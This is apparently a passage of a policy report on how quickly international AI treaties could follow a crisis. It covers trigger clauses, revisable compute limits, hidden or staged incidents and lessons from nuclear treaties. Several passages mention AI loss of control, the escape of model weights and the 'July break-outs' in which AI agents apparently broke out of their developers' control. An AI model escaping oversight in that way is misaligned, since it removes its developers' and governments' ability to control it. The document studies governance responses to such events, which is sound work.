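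| From shock to treaty text | Months | Doublings | A one-hour limit would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl to the two conventions | 5 | 1.25 | 2.4 hours |
| Ozone hole paper to the Montreal Protocol | 28 | 7 | 128 hours |
| Iraq's admission to the Additional Protocol | 70 | 17.5 | about 185,000 hours |

The last figure is more than ninety years of one person's work. It is better read as a sign that nobody can extrapolate this trend for six years than as a forecast. If the doubling time were eight months instead of four, the growth factors would be about 1.5, 11 and 430. The factors for ozone and Iraq would still be large, but they depend heavily on the doubling time, which is uncertain.

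Task length describes the tests on which a system succeeds at a chosen rate, not how dangerous the system is. A system that handles tasks ten times as long is not necessarily ten times as dangerous.

The delays are a biased sample because all three shocks led to a treaty text. Including failures such as the biological weapons protocol would make governments look much slower. The table also measures time only up to adoption, and the text adopted fastest required the least of governments.

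The comparison still helps show how quickly governments would need to act. If they started from nothing after an incident and worked at the speed of the ozone talks, their text would apply to systems about seven doublings beyond the ones that caused the alarm. To match the pace set after Chernobyl, they would have to finish a treaty text by 16 December 2026, five months after Hugging Face disclosed the July attack. None of the responses so far has started treaty negotiations.

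### Designs that join the two routes

Drafting in advance is the most obvious way to shorten the delay. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that states settle the scope, definitions and main duties in calm conditions, and leave separate modules to fit the particular crisis. They cite the draft amendment on HFCs as a precedent, since it was ready years before governments agreed in Kigali. But states with that draft in hand still bargained for seven years, so preparing a text early saves only the time needed to write it. The IAEA's guidelines are a better precedent because governments had already argued over much of their content before Chernobyl.

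#### Triggers and escalation criteria

A trigger clause obliges states to meet or act once a defined event occurs or a defined threshold is reached. The scoring of large banks works this way. For AI, the event is hard to choose. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) drew up eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. The criteria include whether AI contributed, whether earlier incidents had the same cause, how severe the harm is and whether it crosses borders.

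Gomez and colleagues tried their criteria on ten incidents. Under the criteria, five warranted international coordination, two an alert, and three no international response. The criteria worked best for sudden events in which AI had an identifiable role, such as a state-backed espionage campaign that used an AI coding tool. They worked less well for harms that built up slowly. The sample is small, the researchers were testing their own design, and they accept that other assessors might judge the cases differently.

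Their criticism of existing law is more useful than the scores. California's law on frontier AI treats the theft of model weights as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The EU's AI Act also requires harm in nearly every category. But a developer may see its model help someone design a weapon and never find out whether anyone built it. The International Health Regulations avoid this problem with a short list of diseases, including smallpox, that governments must always report, however few the cases. Gomez and colleagues would put three kinds of AI incident on such a list:

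- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- the theft or escape of model weights
- a developer's loss of control over its system

The July break-outs would probably have qualified as a loss of control without anyone having to count the damage.

Triggers don't work for harms that are always present. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07 percent of its weekly users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A trigger that responded to this condition would always be on, but without such a trigger, nobody would act. Gomez and colleagues suggest agreeing on a normal rate and responding to abnormal increases. That requires regular measurement, so scheduled review would work better here than waiting for a shock.

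No binding AI framework requires developers to report near misses, according to Gomez and colleagues, whereas aviation rules require investigators to study them without assigning blame. Near-miss reports would give regular reviews evidence in years without a disaster, and would partly answer the complaint that people recognise warnings only in hindsight.

#### Changing the limits

Agreements need a quick way to change technical limits, because a fixed limit on computing permits more capable systems as training methods improve. Suppose better methods double what a given amount of computing can achieve each year. If a revision takes 25 months to come into force, as the London ozone amendment did, the old limit will by then allow systems about four times as capable. If it takes eight months, as the London adjustment did, the old limit will allow systems about 1.6 times as capable.

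This is a strong argument for putting the numbers in an annex that members can revise by vote or by tacit acceptance. Scher and colleagues would let the thresholds change after their treaty takes effect and would require only a small number of parties to agree to modifications. The United States and China would be the first members of its governing council. That would be quick, but other countries would have little say, just as poorer countries had little say in the bank rules. Requiring separate majorities from different groups of countries, as the ozone treaty does, would be slower but probably easier for other countries to accept.

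Limits may also need to loosen. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, found that none of the arms control and environmental treaties surveyed sets conditions for ending once it has achieved its purpose. Finke recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set conditions for safe development. States could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, a period chosen because the fastest-built large AI data centre took about that long.

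A fixed period also has risks. As Finke points out, developers could spend the time preparing to race ahead when the period ends. If the limits expire unless states vote to renew them, a state that dislikes them only has to block renewal, as Russia did with the Syrian chemical weapons inquiry.

### Hidden and staged incidents

Once an incident has legal consequences, someone has a reason to hide it. Gomez and colleagues point out that developers usually see the first signs of danger and have the least incentive to report them. Suppose a company loses 1 unit through embarrassment if it reports an incident. If it hides the incident, it has a 20 percent chance of being discovered and penalized 20 units, an average loss of 4, so it reports. A new trigger clause then suspends the company's product after every report, which adds a loss of 10. The company would now lose 11 units by reporting, so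 it hides the incident, and governments know less than they did before the stricter rule.

Governments could make incidents more likely to be discovered by protecting whistleblowers and collecting reports from victims. In July, the victim disclosed the attack before OpenAI had identified its own agents. Governments could also require reports but, as in aviation, respond with an investigation rather than a penalty. States hide incidents as well, as the Soviet government did after the anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk.

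The opposite hazard is that someone stages an incident. A government that wanted a rival's AI programme halted could arrange a break-in that seemed to come from the rival's systems, and a company could do the same to a competitor. Computer logs are easier to forge than radioactive fallout. This hazard is a guess based on incentives, however, since none of the cases above involves a staged accident.

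It would therefore be safer for a trigger to start a meeting and a joint investigation than to impose limits automatically. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend joint attribution, in the short term through informal links among allied experts and intelligence agencies, but a rival would probably dismiss that group's findings. They prefer a more inclusive body, such as the UN's scientific panel, for the later study of what went wrong, and such a body seems the better choice for attribution too.

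### How far nuclear history can guide AI

Many of these designs borrow from nuclear treaties. Hatz cites critics who raise several good objections to this. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the whole economy. Private companies do much of the AI research, and experts disagree about the risks. AI is also harder to detect, because anyone who has a model's weights can copy them, whereas a reactor stays in one place.

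The AI chip is the closest counterpart to uranium or plutonium, which is why Scher and colleagues want to count chips. But better methods keep increasing what each chip can achieve, so inspectors would learn less from an accurate count each year.

Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful where the two fields differ, partly because it shows which policies would fail. For example, on one reading Hatz reports, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan as an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent. An AI treaty that fixed the present ranking of countries would give China the same reason to refuse, and one that let China catch up would be hard for any American government to sign.
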